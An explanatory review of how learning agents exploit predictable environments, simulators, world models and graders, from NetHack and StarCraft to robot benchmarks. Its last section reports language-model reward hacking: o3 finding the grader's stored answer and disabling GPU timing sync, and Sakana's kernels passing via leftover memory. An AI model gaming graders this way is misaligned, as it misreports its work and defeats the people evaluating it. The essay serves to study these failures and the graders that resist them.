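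Fresh seeds stop an agent from replaying a memorized path, but not from working out the generator's state within an episode. Küttler and colleagues left NetHack's own rules unchanged, so they instead forbid researchers to manipulate the random number generator at test time, citing SWAGGINZZZ as an example. They also forbid saving and reloading during a test, but place no restrictions on training.

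A ban on manipulating the random number generator is easier to apply to a bot like SWAGGINZZZ, whose makers wrote the manipulation themselves, than to a trained neural network. If a network learned to bump into walls at useful moments, its developers might not recognize this as manipulation.

### Neural networks that predict the next number

Whether a network could learn this depends partly on how hard generators are to predict. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on sequences from linear congruential generators (LCGs). They then gave each network the start of a new sequence, generated with constants absent from its training data, and had it predict the next number.

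The results depended on the modulus, which is 16 in the toy generator. When training and test sequences shared a modulus, the networks succeeded up to 2^32, the size of Pokémon Emerald's generator. When the modulus was also new, they succeeded only up to 2^16 and needed at least three layers, whereas one layer could handle the shared-modulus task at small moduli. For the larger generators, the training data covered about a million combinations of constants for each shared modulus, and about four million sequences for the new-modulus task. The networks had to see more of a sequence as the modulus grew, but in the shared-modulus task, a modulus 16 times larger only doubled the amount.

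The toy generator has the weakness that the networks exploited. Its values alternate between even and odd, and any two values eight places apart in the cycle differ by 8, such as 0 and 8 or 3 and 11. Someone who has seen eight values in a row can write down the other eight without knowing the rule. In binary, the lowest digit of such a generator's values repeats every two steps, the next every four, and so on. Tao and colleagues found that their network copied the low digits from 2, 4, 8 or more steps back, as far back as it could, and used other earlier numbers to work out the high digits.

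Designers can hide this pattern. Emerald's generator returns only the upper 16 of its 32 bits, which leaves out the bits that repeat soonest. Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) go further and scramble an LCG's state before releasing any of it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, found that transformers could predict PCGs too, even when the generator released only one bit at a time. This worked for moduli up to 2^22, with networks of up to 50 million parameters and up to 5 billion tokens of training data. For the largest moduli, the training data had to include sequences from generators with smaller moduli.

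The length of sequence the network needs grows much faster here, roughly with the square root of the modulus. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses a PCG with 128 bits of state. If the same growth continued, the network would need about 2^64 numbers to predict its output, far more than any agent could observe.

An agent in a game would also have a harder task than these transformers, which saw the generator's outputs in order and were trained only to predict the next one. A NetHack player sees only the effects of some random numbers, and according to the TAEB post, monsters' movements and other events use up an unknown number of others in between. None of these experiments involved an agent learning to predict a generator from a game's rewards. An agent that can write and run its own programs wouldn't have to learn that way, since it could search the possible seeds with code, as the makers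 of SWAGGINZZZ did.

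## Benchmarks that can be solved without looking at the state

If an environment barely varies, an agent doesn't need to steer or predict its random number generator. Researchers have found so little variation in several popular benchmarks that a policy can do well while ignoring most of what it could observe. The most direct way to check a benchmark for this is to train a policy that can't observe anything and see what it scores.

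### StarCraft battles played blind

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit, and together they must destroy an enemy army run by the game's built-in AI. Winning takes coordinated tactics such as focus fire, where the whole team attacks one enemy at a time, and kiting, where a unit draws enemies into a chase while staying out of their reach. By 2022, the best algorithms won almost every battle in most of the scenarios.

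However, every battle on a given map starts with the same units in nearly the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents could win by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. They trained full and blind versions of two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. The full version received the usual observations plus the time step. The blind version received only the time step and the agent's own identity number, so it could learn only which actions each unit should favor at each moment. As the first section showed, such a policy can be optimal if the starting state and the game's responses are fixed.

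On four maps (bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z), blind MAPPO did as well as full MAPPO. The names describe the armies, so each side in 3s5z has three stalkers and five zealots. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, where the agents' marines are outnumbered, blind MAPPO still won often, though much less often than full MAPPO. Blind MAPPO learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, but blind QMIX did well there.

Both blind algorithms failed on only four maps: corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The agents are outnumbered on all four, which probably leaves less room for mistakes. But being outnumbered doesn't by itself make observation necessary, since a blind policy can win with two units against 64 on 2c_vs_64zg.

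The blind policies still received some information about the state, because Ellis and colleagues gave them the game's list of currently available actions, which includes an attack on a given enemy only while that enemy is in range. For example, a unit with a fixed order of preference (attack enemy 3, then attack enemy 4, then walk forward) will switch targets when enemy 3 moves out of range, because that attack is no longer on the list. The results therefore show that most SMAC maps require very little observation, which is a slightly weaker claim than that they require none.

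Ellis and colleagues ran a second test on QMIX policies that had trained with full observations. At each step, QMIX estimates a value, which is the total reward the team will earn from then on. The researchers recorded about 12,000 episodes per policy, hid every feature of the game, and trained another network to predict the values from the time step alone. The typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the mean value for most of an episode and about 15 percent at its peak. Hidden features did not cause all of this error, since on 5m_vs_6m the network was off by 14 percent even with every feature visible. Hiding all the features added at most 7 percentage points on any SMAC map.

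This is weaker evidence than the blind policies, because the value can be predictable even when the right action is not. A team that nearly always wins will collect its reward on a fairly regular schedule, even if every unit chooses its targets based on what it observes.

### Random armies and noisy observations

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to remove this weakness. At the start of each episode, the program draws both armies at random from three unit types. It either scatters the agents' units on one side of the map and mirrors their positions for the enemy, or puts the agents' units in the center with enemies along the diagonals. SMACv2 also gives each unit type its own sight and attack ranges, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for every type.

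A blind MAPPO policy trained on SMACv2 for 10 million steps didn't learn to play well on any map, including maps where the full policies often won. In the value-prediction test, hiding all the features now added at least 12 percentage points to the error.

This shows that an agent has to observe the state at least once, but not that it has to keep observing it. All the new variation enters at the start of the episode, so SMACv2 is still open to the objection that Machado and colleagues raised against random starts. An agent might do well by planning from the first frame and ignoring everything after it. It would need to be good at planning, because there are far too many starts to memorize a plan for each. Ellis and colleagues don't report testing such a policy.

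*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) treats random starts as only part of what a benchmark needs. Real sensors are noisy, but SMACv2 doesn't add noise to what its agents measure. The paper's own version, MessySMAC, keeps the original maps but makes the agents take some random steps before the episode officially begins, while the enemy can already attack them. Each measured value in an observation also has some probability of flipping its sign. The main experiments used 10 random steps and a 15 percent chance of a flip. Increasing either setting lowered the win rates of all the algorithms compared.

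The random steps leave the units in unpredictable places, which can ruin a memorized list of actions. The flipped signs don't affect the list, because the policy following it ignores its observations. On its own, observation noise would give blind policies a relative advantage, because it makes observations less useful to other policies. Such noise is a good test of whether agents can infer the true state from unreliable observations. But Phan and colleagues didn't run a blind policy on MessySMAC, and the falling win rates don't measure how much a policy needs to observe there.

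### Walking without sensors

A simple experiment on simulated walking shows how little sensor noise matters to a policy that doesn't use sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, used five standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a simulated body earns reward mainly for moving forward. Their policy moves each joint back and forth along a wave:

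q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

where q is the joint's target angle at time t, a is the size of the swing, b is its center and φ shifts the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so that a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All the joints share these two speeds. A search algorithm adjusts the numbers to get the highest total reward per episode. Since nothing in the formula depends on the body's state, a program could compute every target angle before the episode starts.

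The table compares the oscillators' average scores after a million training steps with those of two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. The last column shows the oscillators' scores after three million steps.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3× training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
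| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

(PPO's results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the margin of error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

The oscillators roughly match PPO with about a dozen adjustable numbers. PPO has about 800 times as many, and SAC about 27,000 times as many. On Swimmer, the oscillators need only two adjustable numbers. In the short program that Raffin and colleagues published for Swimmer, both joints swing 0.62 times per second, and the second joint is offset from the first by 0.95 of a cycle.

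As in SMAC, the policy has some hidden help, here from a standard controller that reads each joint's actual angle and speed to convert the target angles into forces. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. They suggest that additional oscillators could replace it, since the forces also look periodic, but they haven't tried this.

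These scores may not reveal a flaw in the benchmark. Walking is rhythmic, so starting with sine waves already builds in a lot of knowledge about the answer. The best evidence for this view comes from a real robot. Raffin and colleagues trained both SAC and the oscillators to run in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springy joints, then transferred the policies to the real one. SAC's average speed fell from 0.81 meters per second to 0.04, because it had learned jerky movements that the real motors couldn't follow. The oscillators slowed from 0.55 to 0.36, which was still the fastest walk recorded for that robot. A policy that relied on the simulator repeating itself exactly would have failed on a real floor. The oscillators' gait tolerated small errors, unlike the Brute's memorized Atari openings.

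It is still a mistake to treat the benchmark's scores as evidence that an agent can balance or react, because nothing in the standard tasks pushes the body off course. When Raffin and colleagues added random shoves, the oscillators' scores dropped, as expected for a policy that can't detect when it is falling. In Swimmer, the oscillators outscored every learning algorithm in the comparison, so a high score there doesn't show whether an agent uses its sensors.

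SAC's large lead in the other four tasks reflects both what it gains from its sensors and what the oscillators lose by being so simple. Sine waves are a very restricted kind of open-loop policy, and a more complicated sequence of forces could do better in a simulator that repeats itself.

### Robot arms that reach for the usual place

The same question now matters for robot manipulation, where LIBERO is a standard benchmark. LIBERO simulates a robot arm doing household tasks, such as picking up the salad dressing and placing it in a basket. Most models tested on it are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They learn each task from 50 human demonstrations. Scores are close to the maximum, and *DRAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 99 percent.

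*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions too small to see. Its extended benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), which introduces a competing model, reproduces the public leaderboard. On that leaderboard, OpenVLA, an early open model, succeeds about 95 percent of the time when only the objects' appearance or the wording changes, but never when objects trade places. The stronger model π0.5 averages 96 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

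Singh and Kanjilal also tested π0.5 on LIBERO's ten object-picking tasks with the target object moved from its usual place. The model succeeded in every episode when the object was not moved. When the object was moved in one direction, the model succeeded in 91 percent of episodes at 7 cm, about 60 percent at 14 cm and 11 percent at 28 cm. It never succeeded at 35 cm, though in half of those episodes the object was beyond the arm's reach.

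The leaderboard's results for changed tasks are harder to trust because the models may have been given the wrong instructions. LIBERO-PRO's code takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so the usual test program gives the model the old instruction and then checks for the new goal. π0.5's score of about 1 percent on these tasks therefore may not mean that it can't follow a new instruction. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't establish which instructions the leaderboard models had received, but they cite an independent test, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 succeeded 26 percent of the time with the right instruction, which is much better but still poor.

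*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of changes. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the ten models it tested. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of OpenVLA, and π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
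| Wording of instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

The results for wording were relatively good because models largely ignored the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on the object-picking tasks hardly changed. When they instead asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models still tended to go for the original object. The scene had been enough to identify the task during training, so the model had little reason to use the instruction.

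Newer models do better on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75 percent on LIBERO and 80.03 percent on the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 and 87.8 percent for its own model. Progress has been uneven, though. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares seven existing models. Their best score with a moved camera is 80.2 percent, compared with 56.4 for OpenVLA-OFT. With a changed object layout, their best is 75.1 percent, compared with 74.2 for OpenVLA-OFT.

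### Replayed movements or familiar scenes

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these models memorize action sequences. When they removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement.

LIBERO also allows the look-once strategy that SMACv2 leaves open. Wang (2026) found in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* that a program can succeed in 70 percent of LIBERO episodes by picking the nearest recorded demonstration and playing it back open-loop. The program has to choose the right demonstration, so it isn't entirely blind, but it doesn't correct its movements during playback.

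The neural networks are not simply replaying recorded movements, however. A recorded movement works equally well wherever the camera is, because moving the camera doesn't change the position of the arm or the objects. A model replaying one would have kept its score in that test, but OpenVLA's fell from 76.5 percent to 1.1 percent. Fei and colleagues also replaced all the camera images with black frames, and success rates dropped to nearly zero. And π0.5 succeeded 60 percent of the time with the object 14 cm from its usual place, which would be unlikely if it always reached for the same spot.

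Most of these results could be explained by a model that uses the images to identify the task and estimate its progress, then makes the movement that usually comes next. Such a model would reach for a missing bottle because the rest of the scene looks familiar, and it would fail with a new camera angle because nothing looks familiar. Its policy is closed-loop, like that of the Amidar agent that was confused by a single filled-in line. LIBERO's lack of variation encourages this overfitting to a narrow set of scenes, but adding randomness to the arm's movements wouldn't necessarily fix it.

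Singh and Kanjilal tested their own model, RageVLA, for replay more directly. RageVLA receives camera images and a list of the objects and their positions, and it trained on demonstrations with the objects moved and rotated at random. The researchers swapped the positions in the list, so that each object had another's position, but left the scene and the images unchanged. In LIBERO's original layouts, success fell from 96.5 percent to 21.5 percent. A memorized movement would still have worked there, so the model must have been acting on the listed positions.

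Several new benchmarks extend LIBERO in other ways. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts episodes from recorded failures, and *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how much each policy's performance changes from its own score under normal conditions. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026) is the most relevant to the look-once strategy because the target object moves during the episode. In the demonstrations, it moves at 9 cm per second along a straight, curved or zigzag path. An arm that plans its whole movement from the first image will miss unless it can predict where the object is going.

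### Opponents that follow a script

An environment can also be predictable because the agent's opponent is. Phan and colleagues note that the enemy army in SMAC follows handcrafted rules. The agent has no reason to expect such an opponent to change its strategy, and it may learn habits that work only against that opponent.

The video game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, illustrates the problem. If the computer's paddle always stays level with the ball, an agent can return every shot by copying that paddle's height, without ever using the ball's position. It would score the same as an agent that watches the ball.

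To catch an agent that copies the opponent's paddle instead of watching the ball, the tester has to change how the opponent moves, for example by making its paddle stop after each return until the ball comes back. The game would be no harder for a player watching the ball, but the agent that copies the paddle would start to miss. A blind policy wouldn't reveal this shortcut, because the agent needs to see the screen to use it. Random starts wouldn't remove it, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball wherever the ball begins.

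SMACv2 randomizes the armies and their starting positions, but the built-in AI still controls the enemy. Its blind-policy test shows that agents have to observe the battle, but not whether they have learned tactics that would work against a different enemy.

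## Exploiting the noise, or the lack of noise, in simulators

An agent that beats a scripted Pong opponent by copying its paddle will keep winning as long as it plays that opponent. But engineers often train robot controllers in a simulator and then run them on a real machine, where any habit that depends on a quirk of the simulator may fail. Training tends to produce such habits because the optimizer compares policies only by their simulated scores. A policy that works only because the simulated wheels never slip can score as high as one that would also drive well on a real machine.

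### A robot that turned exactly ninety degrees

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the Reality Gap*, tested how much noise such a simulator should contain. They based their simulator on measurements of a real Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They then evolved small neural networks for two tasks, driving around without hitting obstacles and driving toward a desk lamp.

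For each task, they ran evolution five times with no noise, five times with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. They then copied the evolved networks to the real robot. Each network got a mark out of ten for the quality of its behavior in simulation and another for how closely the real robot's behavior matched the simulation. The table shows the average marks.

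| Noise in simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level gave the best results on every measure. The smaller differences mean little, because the researchers assigned the scores themselves and each average covered only five networks. But two of the failures show what went wrong.

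Without noise, the simulated robot always reacts identically to the same situation. One network exploited this by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which let it circle the room forever and score well. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not repeat the loop. Because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things.

A light-seeker evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It had a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its behavior in simulation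 scored 7 out of 10, but the match between its simulated and real behavior scored 2, the lowest mark in the study.

### Noise that a controller can count on

The excess noise caused trouble because it was present in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argues that a controller can come to depend on noise, just as it can on any other feature that stays the same across trials. A simulator should therefore vary between trials as well as during them.

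A controller has to depend on some features of the simulator, such as how the wheels respond to commands. Jakobi's rule is to vary these slightly, so that the controller learns to tolerate the simulator's errors. Everything the controller should not depend on must vary so widely that no controller can score reliably by using it.

Jakobi tried this on a task that requires memory. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a lamp on its left or right, and must turn toward the same side at a T-junction. The simulator replaced the junction by suddenly moving the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another and rotating it by 90 degrees. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so that controllers had to ignore them. He also varied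 the robot's starting direction, the corridor's length and its width (13 to 23 cm).

One network, evolved in a simulator of about 300 lines of code, then controlled the real robot in 60 trials, and the robot turned the correct way in all of them. Twenty of these trials took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator. However, the experiment had no comparison network evolved with these features held fixed, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the variation.

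### Domain randomization

Robotics researchers now call the general approach domain randomization. The formula from the first section needs one more term to describe it:

s' = f(s, a, u, ξ)

As before, u is a random input that changes at every step. The new term, ξ, stands for the simulator's settings, such as friction or the sensitivity of a sensor, which the program draws once at the start of each episode. Training looks for the policy with the highest score averaged over many values of ξ. Training on many seeds works the same way. Sticky actions are part of u, because at each step there is a fixed chance that the previous action repeats.

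Suppose careful control earns 60 points at any simulator settings, while a trick earns 100 at some settings and nothing at others. If the simulator is fixed at settings where the trick works, the trick scores higher. If the settings are randomized and the trick works at only 10% of them, it averages 10 points, and training should discard it. But if it works at 70% of them, it averages 70 points and still outscores careful control, so the settings have to vary enough to make the trick fail often.

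A policy with memory might also work out the settings early in the episode and use the trick only where it works. With the trick that works a tenth of the time, it would average 64 points, slightly more than careful control alone. The policy would be safe on a real robot only if it recognized that the trick doesn't work there. Jakobi warns that with wider variation, evolution may fail to find any reliable controller.

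### Fireballs that never arrive

A world model, or learned simulator, is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next. An agent can train on these predictions instead of in the environment. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for Take Cover, a scenario based on the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100.

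They recorded 10,000 games in which the agent acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the agent's action and a running memory of the game. They then trained a very small controller using only these predictions in place of the game.

In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These moves don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller's inputs included the predictor's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

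The remedy was to make the predictions more random. The predictor assigns probabilities to several possible outcomes, and the program draws one of them. A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls the draw, usually by replacing each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10 percent chance of throwing a fireball at a temperature of 1, that chance rises to about 16 percent at 1.30. It falls to about 1 percent at 0.50 and about 3 in 10 billion at 0.10.

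Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. For comparison, random play averages 210 in the real game, and the leading entry on a public leaderboard had averaged 820.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
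| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored nearly perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, where the extra randomness made play harder. At 1.30, the model was probably too unpredictable to learn from well, although the controller's scores in the real game varied much less.

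The table is weaker evidence about cheating than it looks. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never shoot, so the controller had no fireballs to dodge and no need to cheat. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back, which would have improved the real scores even if no controller had exploited the model. The comparison between 1.00 and 1.15 is cleaner because the model produces fireballs at both temperatures. From 1.00 to 1.15, the real score rose by 224 while the score inside the model fell. Over 100 games, chance variation between games is unlikely to explain a difference that large, though chance variation between training runs could.

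Jakobi's warning applies here as well. The temperature stays constant during training, so a controller could come to depend on that amount of randomness, as the light-seeker did. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 evidently didn't, at least not enough to hurt its performance.

### Why better predictions are not enough

Researchers now train robot policies inside large video models, which can wrongly predict that an action will succeed. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where the model predicts a successful grasp but the real attempt fails. A policy rewarded for these false successes learns to produce more of them.

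*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it proves that such a pair exists whenever the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or every policy scores the same. Adding randomness leaves the model imperfect, so it can't remove the problem entirely.

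The paper also works out how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model and reality can't prefer opposite policies by more than ε each if the planning horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With an error of 1 percent and a horizon of 10 steps, ε is about 0.8 points out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 50 out of 100, so the guarantee is very weak.

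Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards when its agent swung up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that this is because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Jiang and colleagues start some imagined episodes near critical moments, which leaves less time for errors to build up. They also retrain the model on fresh episodes from the improved policy. On LIBERO, the robot-arm benchmark from the previous section, their method raised a weak policy's success rate from 40.5 to 69.5 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for an earlier method without these safeguards. On a real Franka arm, success rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent.

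Exploitation may also take time to appear. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a policy trained inside a video model improved from 61.7 to 73.2 percent in the LIBERO simulator, and the video model's estimates were never off by more than 1.6 points. But training was deliberately limited to 200 steps.

Better predictions don't guarantee better policies. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, fine-tuned 18 copies of a published world model for a four-legged robot. All 18 were better than the original at predicting both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. Singh tested the policies in a hand-built physics simulation, not on a real robot.

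### Penalties and repairs

The usual defense is pessimism, or penalizing the agent for going where the model is uncertain. This requires a good estimate of the uncertainty. Singh found that one published estimate ranked the model's errors well but badly underestimated their size. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within a margin that should have contained 68 percent. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a related penalty, reducing the influence of model-generated segments that look severely wrong.

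Pessimism can also discourage good actions. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies models that predict success for actions that fail. It describes training a model to treat every altered recording as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it also gave low values to actions that worked.

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to repair the model instead. In their example, an agent learns to teleport through walls in a simulated maze. Someone judging the agent's performance might prefer the teleporting route because it is faster, so they propose asking which of two imagined sequences looks more realistic. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. A program made the comparisons in place of people, and the experiment did not test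 whether an agent could still cheat.

### Whether added randomness still helps

In the 2026 work, the effect of randomness depends on where it is added. *WoVR+* (2026) reports that overly random actions during exploration make a robot's movements less smooth and worsen the video model's errors. Jiang and colleagues instead add mild noise to their model's input frames during training, so that it learns to handle its own imperfect output. Their results reflect the combined effect of this noise and their other changes.

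Training in varied environments is closer to what Jakobi proposed. In *Flying on Imagination* (2026), policies trained with world models in diverse simulated environments flew a real quadrotor without further training, as long as the obstacles had shapes similar to those in training.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for noise that makes video models predict a robot failure, while keeping the noise's statistics normal. The models turn a starting pattern of noise into a video, and the same noise, history and actions always give the same video, so the noise plays the role of u. Random draws often miss rare accidents, such as a bag spilling when a robot drops it. Searching instead raised the share of robot failures that the model detected from 54 to 94 percent. The researchers also used the results to give risky demonstrations less weight in training, which raised a robot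 policy's success rate from 39 to 71 percent.

The method searches for failures that random sampling misses. Seo and colleagues didn't test it against an agent trained to exploit the model, and it can't produce outcomes that the model never learned. When they steered a driving model trained without collisions toward a crash, the model couldn't produce one.

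## Language model agents, fixed seeds and repeatable graders

The agents in the earlier sections discovered repeatable features by encountering them many times. A language model agent can sometimes discover them by opening a file, because it can write code and run commands. Suppose a grader sets its seed to 7, draws five lists of numbers and checks whether the agent's program sorts them correctly. An agent that can read the grader's code can run the same lines to get the five lists in advance, then submit a program that recognizes each list and prints a stored answer. The Brute took millions of frames to build its list of actions for an Atari game, but this agent only has to read the grader's code once and doesn't need to have earned any reward in earlier episodes.

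Graders can repeat more than the seed. They may use the same test inputs every time, keep the correct answers in a file, or leave them in memory that the agent's program can access. Many of the best-documented cases involve code for graphics chips, where faster programs score higher and the fastest program skips the required computation.

### How graders check GPU code

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a kernel is a short program that runs on it. Engineers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA, an extension of C and C++. KernelBench, a popular test of whether language models can write kernels, has 250 tasks. In each one, the model gets working code in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and must write a faster kernel with the same output. The grader runs both versions on random inputs, checks that their outputs agree within a small tolerance, and calculates the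 speed-up by dividing PyTorch's running time by the kernel's.

The input values are random, but much else stays the same. Each task uses inputs of a single size, the PyTorch version computes the correct answer on the same machine, and both programs share memory.

### Answers left in memory

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels and improve them over many rounds. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Outsiders could not confirm this, and Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* mentions one user who measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then admitted, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid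 the correctness check in a number of cases.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an audit by the benchmark's own developers, describes how a kernel that does nothing can pass the grader and run extremely fast. The PyTorch reference version writes the correct answer to a block of GPU memory. When the grader no longer needs the block, the memory manager marks it as free but doesn't erase it. The kernel then requests a block of the same size for its output and may get the same one, with the answer still in it.

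*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness, found while training a language model on KernelBench tasks. A kernel that did only part of the work could pass because the leftover memory supplied the rest. This version is harder to spot because the kernel does some real calculations.

Fresh random inputs don't help, because the leftover answer was computed from the current input. The grader could instead run the kernel before the PyTorch version, or overwrite the freed memory with junk.

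It is hard to tell how much of Sakana's original claim came from the exploit. In a later paper, researchers at the company reported speed-ups of up to 2.5x with a stricter grader, but they used different tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

An agent can also deliberately search for the answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel for running totals. The grader had already computed the correct answer. o3's program searched the functions that were running, found the answer among the grader's variables and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

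A do-nothing kernel could arise by accident during training, but o3 wrote a function whose only purpose was to find the answer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

### Outputs that barely change

A program can also pass without computing the answer if the answer is nearly always the same. In Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks among the 200 simpler ones in KernelBench. They flagged a task if all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, or if a new random input changed the output by less than 0.01. They also flagged tasks whose outputs were too uniform or whose PyTorch version was needlessly slow.

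Their most extreme example had a measured speed-up of about 124 times. The task applies a long calculation to a three-dimensional grid, averages the results at each point to a single number, and then applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. When the list has only one number, its share is always 1, so nothing before the softmax affects the output. The kernel wrote 1 as the output. Its code still contained the loops for the long calculation but never used their result, so the compiler could presumably leave them out.

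That kernel gives the right output for every input and seed, so no amount of random testing could catch it. One could argue that spotting the shortcut is good engineering, but the task was supposed to measure how well a model can speed up the long calculation, and the kernel's score doesn't measure that.

Lange and colleagues' own system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 on the 200 tasks, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the flagged tasks. Only part of this drop relates to repeatability. Of the 88 tasks on their lists, 74 have an inefficient PyTorch version and only 22 have outputs that barely respond to the input (some have both problems). The lower figure is also an average over the remaining tasks, not a new measurement of the same kernels.

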